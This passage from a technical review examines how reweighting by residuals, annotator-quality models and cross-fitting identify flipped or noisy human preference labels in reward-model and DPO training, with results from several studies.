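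| Flip rate | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 13% | 28% | 74% |
| 10% | 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |

If 10% of labels are flipped, a contradicted label is probably a flip once d passes 2.2. If 5% are flipped, the threshold is 2.9. Copas's likelihood builds this calculation into the fit, but it needs a flip rate, and people who don't know the rate can't tell how suspicious a residual is.

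The typical size of d depends partly on how developers collect pairs. In the simulation from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a large reward model stood in for the human judge. Chance alone reversed a third of the labels. If every pair had the same d, it would have to be about 0.7 to produce that rate. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so many pairs were presumably close in quality.

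If careless annotators then flipped a random 10% of those labels, about 37% of all labels would contradict the true scores. Flagging every contradiction would catch 66% of the flips (detection) but also flag 34% of the unflipped labels (swamping), and only 18% of the flagged labels would be flips (precision). Flagging only strong contradictions would raise the precision but miss more of the flips, since most flips fall on pairs where no strong contradiction is possible.

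The honest contradictions in the simulation did little harm. Reward models trained on the noisy labels improved with more data along the same kind of curve as those trained on noiseless labels, although the curve fitted slightly less well. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this because it gives minority choices some probability and uses their frequency to estimate the gap between the scores.

### How steady are the annotators?

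Studies that ask people to judge the same thing more than once suggest that real choices are about as noisy as the simulated ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people repeated their choice 68% of the time. This rate would result if each person chose their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the study also counted a move to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice.

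Wu provides a second estimate. The pairs in that experiment came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that already labels each pair, and participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. If the old and new labels were independent choices with the same probabilities, this would imply a typical score difference of about 0.7. At that difference, if 10% of labels are flipped, fewer than one contradiction in five is a flip. Some of the disagreement must come from actual errors in either set of labels, so 0.7 is probably a little low.

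Asking annotators to explain their choices looks like an unpromising way to settle doubtful cases, because a fluent explanation does little to show that a label with a large residual is sound. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps, and the explanations people gave after an unnoticed swap were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for their real choices. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The justification page then displayed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

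Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many annotations don't reflect a preference. They looked for pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

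The researchers sorted the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same by likely cause. They attributed 25 (57%) to annotators having no real preference, as with the greeting. Another 14 looked like preferences made up on the spot, based on whatever the annotator happened to notice. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings of the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. The sorting relies on the researchers' judgment and covers only inconsistent cases, so it does not mean that 57% of all annotations reflect no real preference.

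PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, gave similar results. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

These are ratings of single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier. Their results still matter for reweighting because they found that inconsistency was typical rather than confined to a few bad annotators. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their own repeated items. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation between people, so a project could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

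PluriHarms annotators who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings could be partly an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the link is real, though, giving inconsistent annotators less weight would make the resulting standard stricter as well as less noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether doing so would also produce a better reward model.

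Residuals are especially poor for finding labels from annotators who had no preference. If a reward model gives two greetings nearly equal scores, the margin is close to zero and the residual is close to one half, whichever greeting the annotator picked. None of the rules discussed so far would single out that label. The largest residuals occur on labels from people who firmly prefer an answer that the model confidently scores lower.

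### Disagreement that is not error

Some annotators whose labels contradict the reward model have different tastes from the majority. Suppose 70% of annotators like short answers, 30% like detailed ones, and everyone picks the kind they like nine times out of ten. Then 66% of the labels favour the short answer, and a reward model fitted to all of them will learn that proportion. Of the labels that contradict the model, 79% come from people who like detail and have reported their taste correctly.

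A weighting rule based on residuals would mostly discount these people. For instance, R3M with λ = 0.3 would raise the model's estimate of the share who prefer short answers from 66% to 85%. Honest noise leads to the same exaggeration, but here the discounted labels reflect the preferences of a particular group. A developer who used the scores to judge how contested a question is would underestimate the disagreement.

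One argument for treating disagreement as noise is that a standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't satisfy people who want opposite things and must contradict some of their labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that ordinary DPO treats a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote. This pushes the model to be equally confident about both.

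The method assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. It describes each annotator's reliability by how often they report a preference for one answer, a preference for the other, or a tie, given each possible truth. It alternates between inferring the hidden preferences from these reliabilities and updating the reliabilities from the inferred preferences. It then drops comparisons inferred to be ties and trains the language model on the rest with DPO, giving each comparison more weight the more strongly its reliable annotators agree. This weight is never below one half, so even an evenly split vote keeps half its influence if it isn't dropped as a tie.

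Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods. They describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary that need not be the one correct answer. For some questions, though, it is easy to accept that there is a correct answer. If two programs are meant to sort a list and only one works, an annotator who prefers the broken one has made a mistake, even if the preference is sincere. Rating the same greeting at 10 and then at 100 can't be explained as a minority taste either.

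The case against treating a large residual as a labeling error is that consensus is the wrong standard for many other questions. Wu cites *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 study in which more than 30% of examples showed disagreements with systematic causes, not random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a growing body of work that treats such disagreement as legitimate and tries to represent it, for example by fitting reward models to individuals or predicting a range of scores. Down-weighting minority labels before training would remove the information these methods need.

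*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how poorly a general reward model can predict an individual's preferences. For each of their own questions, participants compared two answers, one of which drew on their personal history with the chatbot. The researchers tested existing reward models on 291 pairs for which participants had called one answer "much better". On average, these models picked the participant's favourite only 59% of the time, even when given the personal history. They also favoured the personalised answers far more often than the participants did. An IRLS loop that relied on these reward models would have treated about 41% of the labels as suspicious. But the labels recorded which answer participants wanted for themselves, and they were the best available judges of that.

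Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or down-weight responses with no preference behind them, and keep genuine minority preferences as training data. Asking annotators the same question again helps separate the two, because a dissenter tends to give the same answer twice, while a guesser often doesn't. Repetition can't catch every misunderstanding, since someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when the project meant "supportive" would also repeat their answer. But it provides evidence that a single residual can't, because a guess and a genuine preference can produce the same residual.

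### Judging annotators instead of labels

The usual response to this problem is to judge each annotator over many comparisons. Suppose honest annotators contradict the fitted scores 28% of the time and random clickers do so 50% of the time. A random clicker is then only 1.8 times as likely as an honest annotator to contradict the scores on a given comparison, so a single contradiction is weak evidence. Over 200 labels, however, an honest annotator's contradiction rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A rate of 50% is about 7 standard deviations above the honest rate, which is too far to attribute to chance.

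Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this idea into the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator k a quality η_k, the probability that this person reports the true preference and not its reverse. The probability of a recorded label becomes

η_k·σ(margin) + (1 − η_k)·σ(−margin).

This is the RW-DPO formula with one reliability per person instead of one per comparison, so Crowd-BT can ignore people who answer at random (η = ½) and still learn from people who are consistently wrong (η near 0), whether out of malice or because they misunderstood the instructions.

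Crowd-BT's fitting alternates much like IRLS. It starts with η = 1 for every annotator and finds the best scores, then holds the scores fixed and finds the best η for each annotator, and repeats. Pairs with very different scores influence η most, because when the scores are equal the label has a probability of one half whatever the annotator's quality. So an annotator who received many pairs with similar scores doesn't lose weight just for being contradicted more often.

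Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated objects with 4,000 labels from 100 annotators. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly. The last column is for a version that first estimated each annotator's quality from five comparisons with known answers.

| Average η | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all η start at 1 | Crowd-BT, η from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
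| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

With an average η of 0.50, the ordinary fit was barely better than chance, but Crowd-BT still identified the reliable annotators. At 0.33, most annotators were more often wrong than right, and Crowd-BT produced an almost exactly reversed ranking from its usual starting point. Reversing all the scores and swapping every η for 1 − η leaves the probability of the labels unchanged, so the labels alone can't be used to tell which version is right. Five known answers per annotator were enough to identify the right one.

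The gain on real data was much smaller. A crowd of 624 people compared 491 documents by reading difficulty, producing 12,728 labels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues note that these annotators were known to be fairly good, and the method estimated about half of them to be perfect, which left little to correct.

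Researchers still build on this approach. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses Crowd-BT as a baseline, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines rater quality with a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model. The 2026 paper also tests models that give each annotator a noise level instead of an η. The choice between these models affects which labels count as suspicious. An annotator with a low η reverses easy and hard comparisons equally often, as someone clicking carelessly might, while an annotator with a high noise level still gets most easy comparisons right and guesses on the close ones.

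These methods are harder to apply to language models. In the reading task, each document appeared in about 50 comparisons, which gave a good estimate of its score before anyone judged the annotators. A language model's answer may appear in only one comparison, so its score has to come from a reward model that generalises from other answers. Any systematic error in that model will make annotators who don't share it seem less reliable.

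Iterative filtering works without a probability model of the annotators' errors. de Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, designed it for websites where people rate items such as films:

1. Give every rater the same weight.
2. Set each film's score to the weighted average of its ratings.
3. For each rater, average the squared differences between their ratings and the films' scores.
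4. Set the rater's new weight to a constant minus that average, and return to step 2 until the scores settle.

This method resembles the IRLS loop, but it gives each person a single weight, based on their average squared residual, that applies to everything they rated. A large constant in the weight formula makes the result nearly a plain average, while a small one greatly reduces the weight of divergent raters. If the constant keeps every weight nonnegative, the loop always converges to the same scores.

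De Kerchove and Van Dooren tested iterative reweighting on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people, to which they added 237 artificial raters who answered at random. The added raters changed the films' scores by a total of 182, compared with 259 under plain averaging. When the researchers replaced the random raters with spammers who gave one favourite film the top rating and everything else the lowest, the total change was 267, compared with 638. A single pass separated the artificial raters from the real ones poorly, and the gap became clear only as the iterations converged. The simulated attackers were naive, as the researchers acknowledge, and a coordinated group can attack more effectively.

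Neither method can tell whether a person disagrees out of carelessness or conviction. If the honest annotators again have a contradiction rate of 28% and a sincere dissenter has a rate of 45%, the dissenter stands out by about 5 standard deviations over 200 labels, compared with 7 for the random clicker. If all the pairs had the same score difference, Crowd-BT would give the dissenter an η of about 0.61 and the random clicker 0.5. At 0.61, a label that agrees with the model keeps about 30% of its usual influence on the scores, and one that contradicts it keeps about 14%. Pooling replaces weak evidence about individual labels with strong evidence about people, but the dissenter's disagreements with the model still lose the most influence.

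*Rating through Voting* (Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic, 2012) defines a voter's trustworthiness by how closely the voter's choices match those of the community, and raises it to a power α before counting votes. In its tests, values of α below 1.5 gave too little protection against unfair voters, while values between 1.5 and 3 worked well. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic warn that large values "increasingly marginalize a significant fraction of honest, but less successful voters", where success means choosing what other people choose. De Kerchove and Van Dooren mention a related filtering method that can settle on several different answers, and suggest that these might be useful if they reflect two trends of opinion. Their own method always returns a single consensus, even when opinion is divided.

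Splitting a person's contradictions by type of question can help distinguish a dissenter from a random clicker when the overall rate doesn't. The dissenter's 45% might consist of 28% on factual questions, the same as everyone else, and 62% on questions of style. A random clicker would be near 50% on both. This comparison requires many labels per person, which many projects don't have. The HelpSteer3-Preference figures given earlier imply roughly 20 to 30 judgments per annotator. With 25 labels, the random clicker's overall rate is only about 2.4 standard deviations from the honest average, and the dissenter's is 1.9. Among 6,400 honest annotators, dozens would look at least as suspicious as the random clicker by chance.

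## Do residuals still mean anything when the reward model can memorise its data?

A residual can reveal a wrong label only until the model fits it. Reward models usually train for one or two passes over their data, so their residuals are often usable, although the model may be only partly trained. Longer training improves the scores but also lets the model memorise wrong labels, which a rule based on residuals then can't detect.

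### When every label fits

Statisticians designed IRLS for data with far more observations than parameters. When a straight line is fitted to a hundred measurements, a bad one stands out with a large residual because the line has only two parameters and can't fit every point. With only two observations, the line passes through both, so a typing error in either one leaves no residual. Large language models are closer to the second case. They have billions of parameters, while a preference dataset may hold 40,000 comparisons, so with enough training they can fit nearly every label.

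*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* shows the problem by splitting the expected training loss into two terms. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true preferences plus ρ times the loss against the wrong ones. Ordinary training pushes both terms down, but a small model can't lower both far, because similar comparisons with opposite labels pull the same parameters in opposite directions. It fits the majority label, and the wrong labels keep large residuals. A model that can fit each comparison separately can lower both terms, so the wrong labels need not keep large residuals.

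A flipped label that starts at a margin of −2 has a residual of 0.88. R3M with λ = 0.3 gives it a weight of 0.34, while weighting by σ(margin) gives it 0.12. If the model memorises the label and its margin rises to +4, the residual drops to 0.02 and the weights rise to 1 and 0.98. RW-DPO also gives full weight to any label that matches the model's prediction.

The technical report *Command A* (2025) describes reward models that memorised so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. The developers therefore trained in two stages on different data, first with a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then on about 350,000 better ones.

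### What the model learns first

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they learn exceptions. Scattered label flips share no pattern, so a model should need longer to fit them. For this reason, researchers working with noisy labels often train briefly, rank the examples by loss, and trust the ones with small losses.

Correct labels can be exceptions too. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare ones by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. Discarding the high-loss examples at step 100 would probably have removed many of the rare digits, although nobody had corrupted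 their labels. The same could happen to a sound judgment about an unusual kind of prompt.

Networks aren't guaranteed to fit correct labels before wrong ones, either. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic from partly wrong labels fitted the wrong labels first. The researchers computed every update from the whole dataset, and they argue that a wrong label can then affect the update more than a correct one. Reward models train on small batches, so this may not apply to them, but it is a good reason to check the order before relying on it.

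*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides such a check for preference data, following 2,000 comparisons, 20% of them flipped, through the first pass of training. The flipped comparisons gradually lost weight relative to the sound ones, and by the end their average weight was 16.9% lower. Even so, most comparisons in the lowest-weighted fifth were sound. The weights came from a measure of how brittle each preference was, so this is only indirect evidence about ordinary residuals.

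### Why weights fade in long training

Even correct weights may not matter if training goes on long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on. After 1,000 passes, the results were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training for most of the weights tried, and the weights had surprisingly little effect even when 5% of the training labels were flipped. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than suspicious labels, but the same explanation applies to both.

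Once a network fits every label, all its margins are positive, and it can lower the loss further only by making them larger. At large margins, the loss is close to e^(−margin). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − log w)).

A weight of 0.1 has the same effect as adding 2.3 to the margin. That shift matters a lot when margins are around 2, but very little when they are around 200. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss, so the final boundary depends on where those examples lie and hardly at all on their weights.

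Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that when a linear model can fit all its labels, the direction of its coefficients converges to the same answer whatever the weights are, provided the weights stay between two positive limits. Convergence is very slow. Their bound on the remaining difference shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

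*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in IRLS. In a linear model trained with squared loss, every update adds some combination of the training examples' features to the coefficients. If there are more coefficients than examples and the examples are linearly independent, only one solution reachable through such updates fits all the labels exactly, so the weights affect how training gets there but not the final model. Zhai and colleagues prove similar results for classification and for very wide networks. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

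The theory assumes that the weights converge to values above zero. R3M meets this assumption because its weights never fall below λ and return to 1 when the model fits the labels, so it should end up close to ordinary training if it runs for long enough. But Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class had a lasting effect where down-weighting did not. A redescending rule that gives a label zero weight early and keeps it there could therefore change the model permanently, whether or not the label was wrong.

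None of this matters much after one or two passes through the data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. Reweighting likewise had an effect early in training in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's digit experiment. It let the network learn rare and common digits at similar speeds by step 70, although their theory predicts no difference at the end of training.

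Driss and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reward models. They learned weights using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, froze them, and trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for a single weighted pass. The weights improved the loss on held-out data at every size. Earlier work cited in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) found that larger models respond less to weights, but the weights clearly still had an effect here. Since these weights came from a trusted dataset, the experiment shows that good weights can matter in a single pass, but not whether residuals can supply them.

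### Too early or too late

At the start of training, residuals contain no information about the labels. A new reward model's last layer usually has random coefficients, so its first scores are arbitrary. In DPO, the model being trained starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and every residual is one half.

When training first reaches a comparison, the model has not yet learned from it, so the residual can't be small because of memorisation. In the first pass, RW-DPO computes its weights at this point. The drawback is that residuals for comparisons early in the shuffled order come from a much weaker model than those near the end. On the second pass the model is better trained, but it has already been updated towards each label once.

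A second epoch (a full pass over the data) seems to have helped RW-DPO identify flipped labels. Luo and colleagues report that, on data with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, flag precision rose from 0.17–0.42 after one epoch to 0.24–0.50 after two. Random flagging would give 0.10–0.30. But the one-epoch runs flagged labels beyond a cut of 0.5 robust scale units, while the two-epoch runs used 0.85. A stricter cut would normally raise precision by itself, so some of the improvement may not come from the second epoch.

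Exactly when the correction starts may matter less. *PLC-DPO* (2026) measures detection by the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. With 20% of labels flipped, that chance was 73.1% when the warm-up lasted for 7% of training and 73.4% when it lasted for 30%. The method makes only 1.9% of its total correction in the first fifth of training anyway.

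Luo and colleagues stopped after two epochs, so their results don't show when precision starts to fall. The results are also for DPO, and a separate reward model may reach that point sooner. The collapse described in *Command A* came in the second epoch, when RW-DPO's flags appeared to be improving.

### Growing margins need a moving cut-off

Margins grow even before the model has memorised much, because widening the margin of a label it already fits still lowers the loss. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traced the source of this growth by writing the margin as the product of the length of the last layer's coefficient vector, the distance between the two answers' features, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the difference in features. The length of the coefficient vector stayed close to 1. In two 3-billion-parameter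 reward models, the mean and spread of the distance between features rose throughout the first epoch.

To see how rescaling the margins affects a fixed cut-off, suppose they are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and a rule flags every label whose margin is below −0.85. Training then multiplies every margin by the same factor, without changing which labels the model contradicts.

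| Margins multiplied by | Flagged below −0.85 | Flagged below −0.85 robust scale units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 4 | 24% | 9% |

If the margins kept growing by a common factor, the share of labels flagged by the fixed cut-off would approach 31%, which is the share of all labels with a negative margin. Dividing by a robust scale, as RW-DPO does, cancels that factor.

Scaling can also hide useful information. If a model has grown more confident because it has become more accurate, a margin of −4 is much stronger evidence of a flip than a margin of −1, but dividing by the scale can make the two look the same. Scaling doesn't solve memorisation either, because once a flip has a positive margin, dividing by a positive number leaves it positive.

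### Cross-fitting

A more direct answer to memorisation is to judge each comparison with a model that did not train on it. Statisticians call this cross-fitting. For a reward model, it could work like this:

1. Divide the comparisons into five groups, or folds, keeping each annotator's comparisons together.
2. For each fold, train a reward model on the other four.
3. Use that model to compute margins for the fold it has not seen, and divide them by their robust scale, since each model has its own.
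4. Turn the margins into weights and train the final reward model on all the data, holding the weights fixed.

*PriFT* (2026) gives some support for fixed weights. It studies supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns to imitate example answers, and weights individual tokens (words or parts of words). Weights computed from the model in training drifted quickly and reinforced their own bias. Weights from a frozen copy of the original model worked better, but their advantage shrank once that copy had trained on as few as 2,000 examples. This approach doesn't transfer directly to preference data, because a new reward model has no useful scores until it has trained on some comparisons.

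The main drawback is the extra compute. Training five models on 80% of the data each takes as much compute as four full runs, so the whole procedure, including the final training run, takes about five times as much as ordinary training. Three rounds of reweighting would take about thirteen times as much. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 models to hold out each comparison five times, and they still describe the number of held-out estimates as a limitation. They were measuring memorisation, not setting weights. They found that their measures agreed closely between a smaller and a larger model, which suggests that a developer could reduce the compute by using small models for the held-out estimates.

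Cross-fitting can't remove errors shared by all the models trained on different folds. In Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, the models relied on simple cues for unseen comparisons, such as favouring answers that were longer or that complied with the request. They generally had to memorise the cases where annotators preferred a refusal or a very short answer. Held-out residuals would make many of those labels look suspicious, even when the annotator was right. Adding folds wouldn't help, because every model would learn the same cues from the same kind of data.

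The models used to judge the labels can also all predict one group's preferences poorly. In one of the two datasets, the models did much worse on unseen comparisons from annotators with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Almost all of the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people like them. Cross-fitted weights would probably have reduced this group's influence again.

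## How well does reweighting work on corrupted preference data?

Reweighting finds most flipped labels in simulations where only clear-cut pairs are flipped. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, RW-DPO caught less than a third of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. The trained model still improved a good deal, but PLC-DPO did as well even though its corrections seem to have fallen on flipped and correct labels alike. A better model is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the bad labels. Most of the language-model results are for DPO. There are fewer tests on separate reward models, and most of them use small networks.

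### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To measure the harm that reweighting has to repair, Wu randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF and left the test labels unchanged. The dataset has 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. The reward models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with two billion. Each trained for one pass over the training data.

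DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The average margin between the two answers' scores shrank much faster. According to a curve that Wu fitted to the results, the margin halved at 16% corruption for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

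Suppose the true score difference between two answers is 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of annotators then prefer the better answer. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, only 73% of the recorded labels favour it. A model that fits this share exactly will estimate a difference of about 1, half the true value, but will still rank the two answers correctly.

The flips also remove information. For close pairs, n comparisons with a share ε of the labels flipped carry roughly as much information as (1 − 2ε)²n clean ones. By that estimate, 160,800 comparisons with 30% flipped are equivalent to about 26,000 clean ones, which is still enough to train a usable reward model.

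Swapping 30% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy only slightly, but it changed which response the model scored higher in about 20% of test pairs, compared with the model trained on unswapped labels. The correlation between its scores and response length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the choices with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. When that model graded its own choices, they scored 0.335 higher than a random answer, but the gain fell to zero for the model trained at 50% corruption. Every corrupted model still gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

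Which labels are wrong also matters. Swapping the 30% of labels with the highest margins left Wu's reward models largely intact, but swapping the 30% with the lowest margins, which Wu treats as the close calls, nearly destroyed them. This is a problem for reweighting, because a residual can reveal an error only where the model strongly favours one answer.

### Tests on separate reward models

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M's capped weights on three simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. The reward models were small networks with two layers of 64 units. A program that knew the true reward labelled pairs of movement clips, with one of three kinds of noise:

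- Stochastic noise made choices more random, especially between clips of similar quality.
- Myopic noise gave too much weight to the end of each clip.
- Irrational noise reversed the labels of the clearest pairs in each batch.

The researchers trained each robot on the learned reward and divided its performance by that of a robot trained on the true reward. Across three levels of each kind of noise, R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 comparisons. At the middle level of stochastic noise, it raised Hopper's result from 0.41 to 0.65 and Ant's from 0.67 to 0.85. It lost only on HalfCheetah at the mildest level of irrational noise, where it scored 0.90 and ordinary training scored 0.94.

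These wins are less decisive than they appear from the count, because many of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviation across ten runs. The researchers also chose each method's settings by the true performance of the resulting robot, which favours R3M because R3M has an extra setting to tune.

At the highest level of irrational noise, where the formula implies that a quarter of the labels were reversed, R3M did better, but neither method worked well. The HalfCheetah score was 0.21 with R3M and 0.09 without it. Reversing the clearest labels therefore severely hurt performance on the robot tasks, although it did little damage to Wu's language reward models. The most harmful type of error seems to depend on the task.

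*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tests separate reward models on language data, but with ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. Its method, SelectiveRM, matches ratings to the model's predictions for similar texts and leaves out a chosen share of the ratings, starting with the worst matches. The researchers converted the ratings to two classes, flipped some of them, and trained small networks on features from an existing reward model. The table shows the mean squared error on unflipped test labels.

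| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 15 other methods | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Existing methods for noisy labels already achieved most of the improvement. When the reward models were used to train chatbots, SelectiveRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. The best share of ratings to keep was about one minus the noise rate, which a real project would have to estimate.

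### Real labels without an answer key

When nobody has flipped labels on purpose, researchers need another way to check the flags. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a second judge in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every comparison. About a quarter of the averages were negative. Others were almost exactly zero, including one for a request to plan a running routine, where one answer asked what kind of running the person was interested in and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for.

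GPT-4 then labelled the validation comparisons, which were sorted into groups of 500 by average margin. It agreed with the original label in 96% of cases in the group with the highest margins, 54% in the group near zero, and 16% in the group with the lowest. GPT-4 and the reward models therefore both disagreed with most of the labels that had strongly negative margins. However, GPT-4 is not a neutral check, because it may share biases with the reward models, such as favouring longer answers.

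In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The two tenths with the lowest margins produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those labels improved the models. The way the researchers selected the labels could produce this result even if the labels were not wrong. A set containing only honest minority choices would, on average, contradict the majority's preferences. Reversing those choices produces labels that agree with the original ten models, so a new model trained on them mostly learns what those models had already learned.

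The comparison on the full training data is also ambiguous. Ordinary training did better on the original human validation labels than training with reversed or softened labels. The models trained on those altered labels performed more steadily on GPT-4's labels and on the labels where GPT-4 and the humans agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had overfitted to noise, but the human labels may also reflect real preferences that GPT-4's labels don't capture.

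GPT-4 judged chatbots trained with the corrected reward models to be clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests. However, one variant that left every label unchanged and only changed the loss to require larger margins also improved on harmful prompts.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the DPO version of R3M on real labels with Llama-2 7B. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 800 prompts per task.

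| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Filter, then repeat DPO | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| SLiC-HF, another preference method | 62.3% | 58.4% |

The filter in the third row trains a DPO model, discards every comparison whose learned margin falls below a threshold, and trains again from the start. This amounts to one round of reweighting with weights of 0 and 1. On summarisation, it beat R3M by half a point but took twice the compute. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so that lead is well within sampling error. On dialogue, the filter did worse than plain DPO. When the researchers flipped some additional labels at random, R3M stayed ahead of DPO on both tasks.

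Claude 3 also agreed less often with the labels that R3M flagged than with the others, which suggests that the flags contain some information. But they give little idea of how many labels are wrong. On HH-RLHF, R3M flagged 1.2% of comparisons, while the average margin across the ten reward models was negative for about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tested Cleanlab, a general tool for finding label errors, on the dataset's individual answers, and it flagged 39% of them. This figure may be high partly because a single answer provides less information than a pair.

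*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) also reports significant noise in HH-RLHF. Its method, Hölder-DPO, uses a redescending loss for DPO and looks for mislabelled comparisons without a clean validation set. Removing the comparisons it flagged also improved models trained with other methods. Hölder-DPO is therefore useful as a filter, but the improvement does not prove that most of the removed labels were wrong.

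### Known flips in a simulation

Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO in simulations where they knew which labels they had flipped. Each comparison had 10 or 50 numerical features, and the true score was a weighted sum of them. In this setting, plain DPO is the same as fitting an ordinary linear reward model. The researchers tuned every method on a separate set of correct labels, which few real projects have.

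In one test, 5% or 10% of labels were flipped, all on pairs whose true scores differed by at least 3.5. An honest annotator chooses the worse answer on such pairs at most 3% of the time.

| Method | Detection | Swamping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
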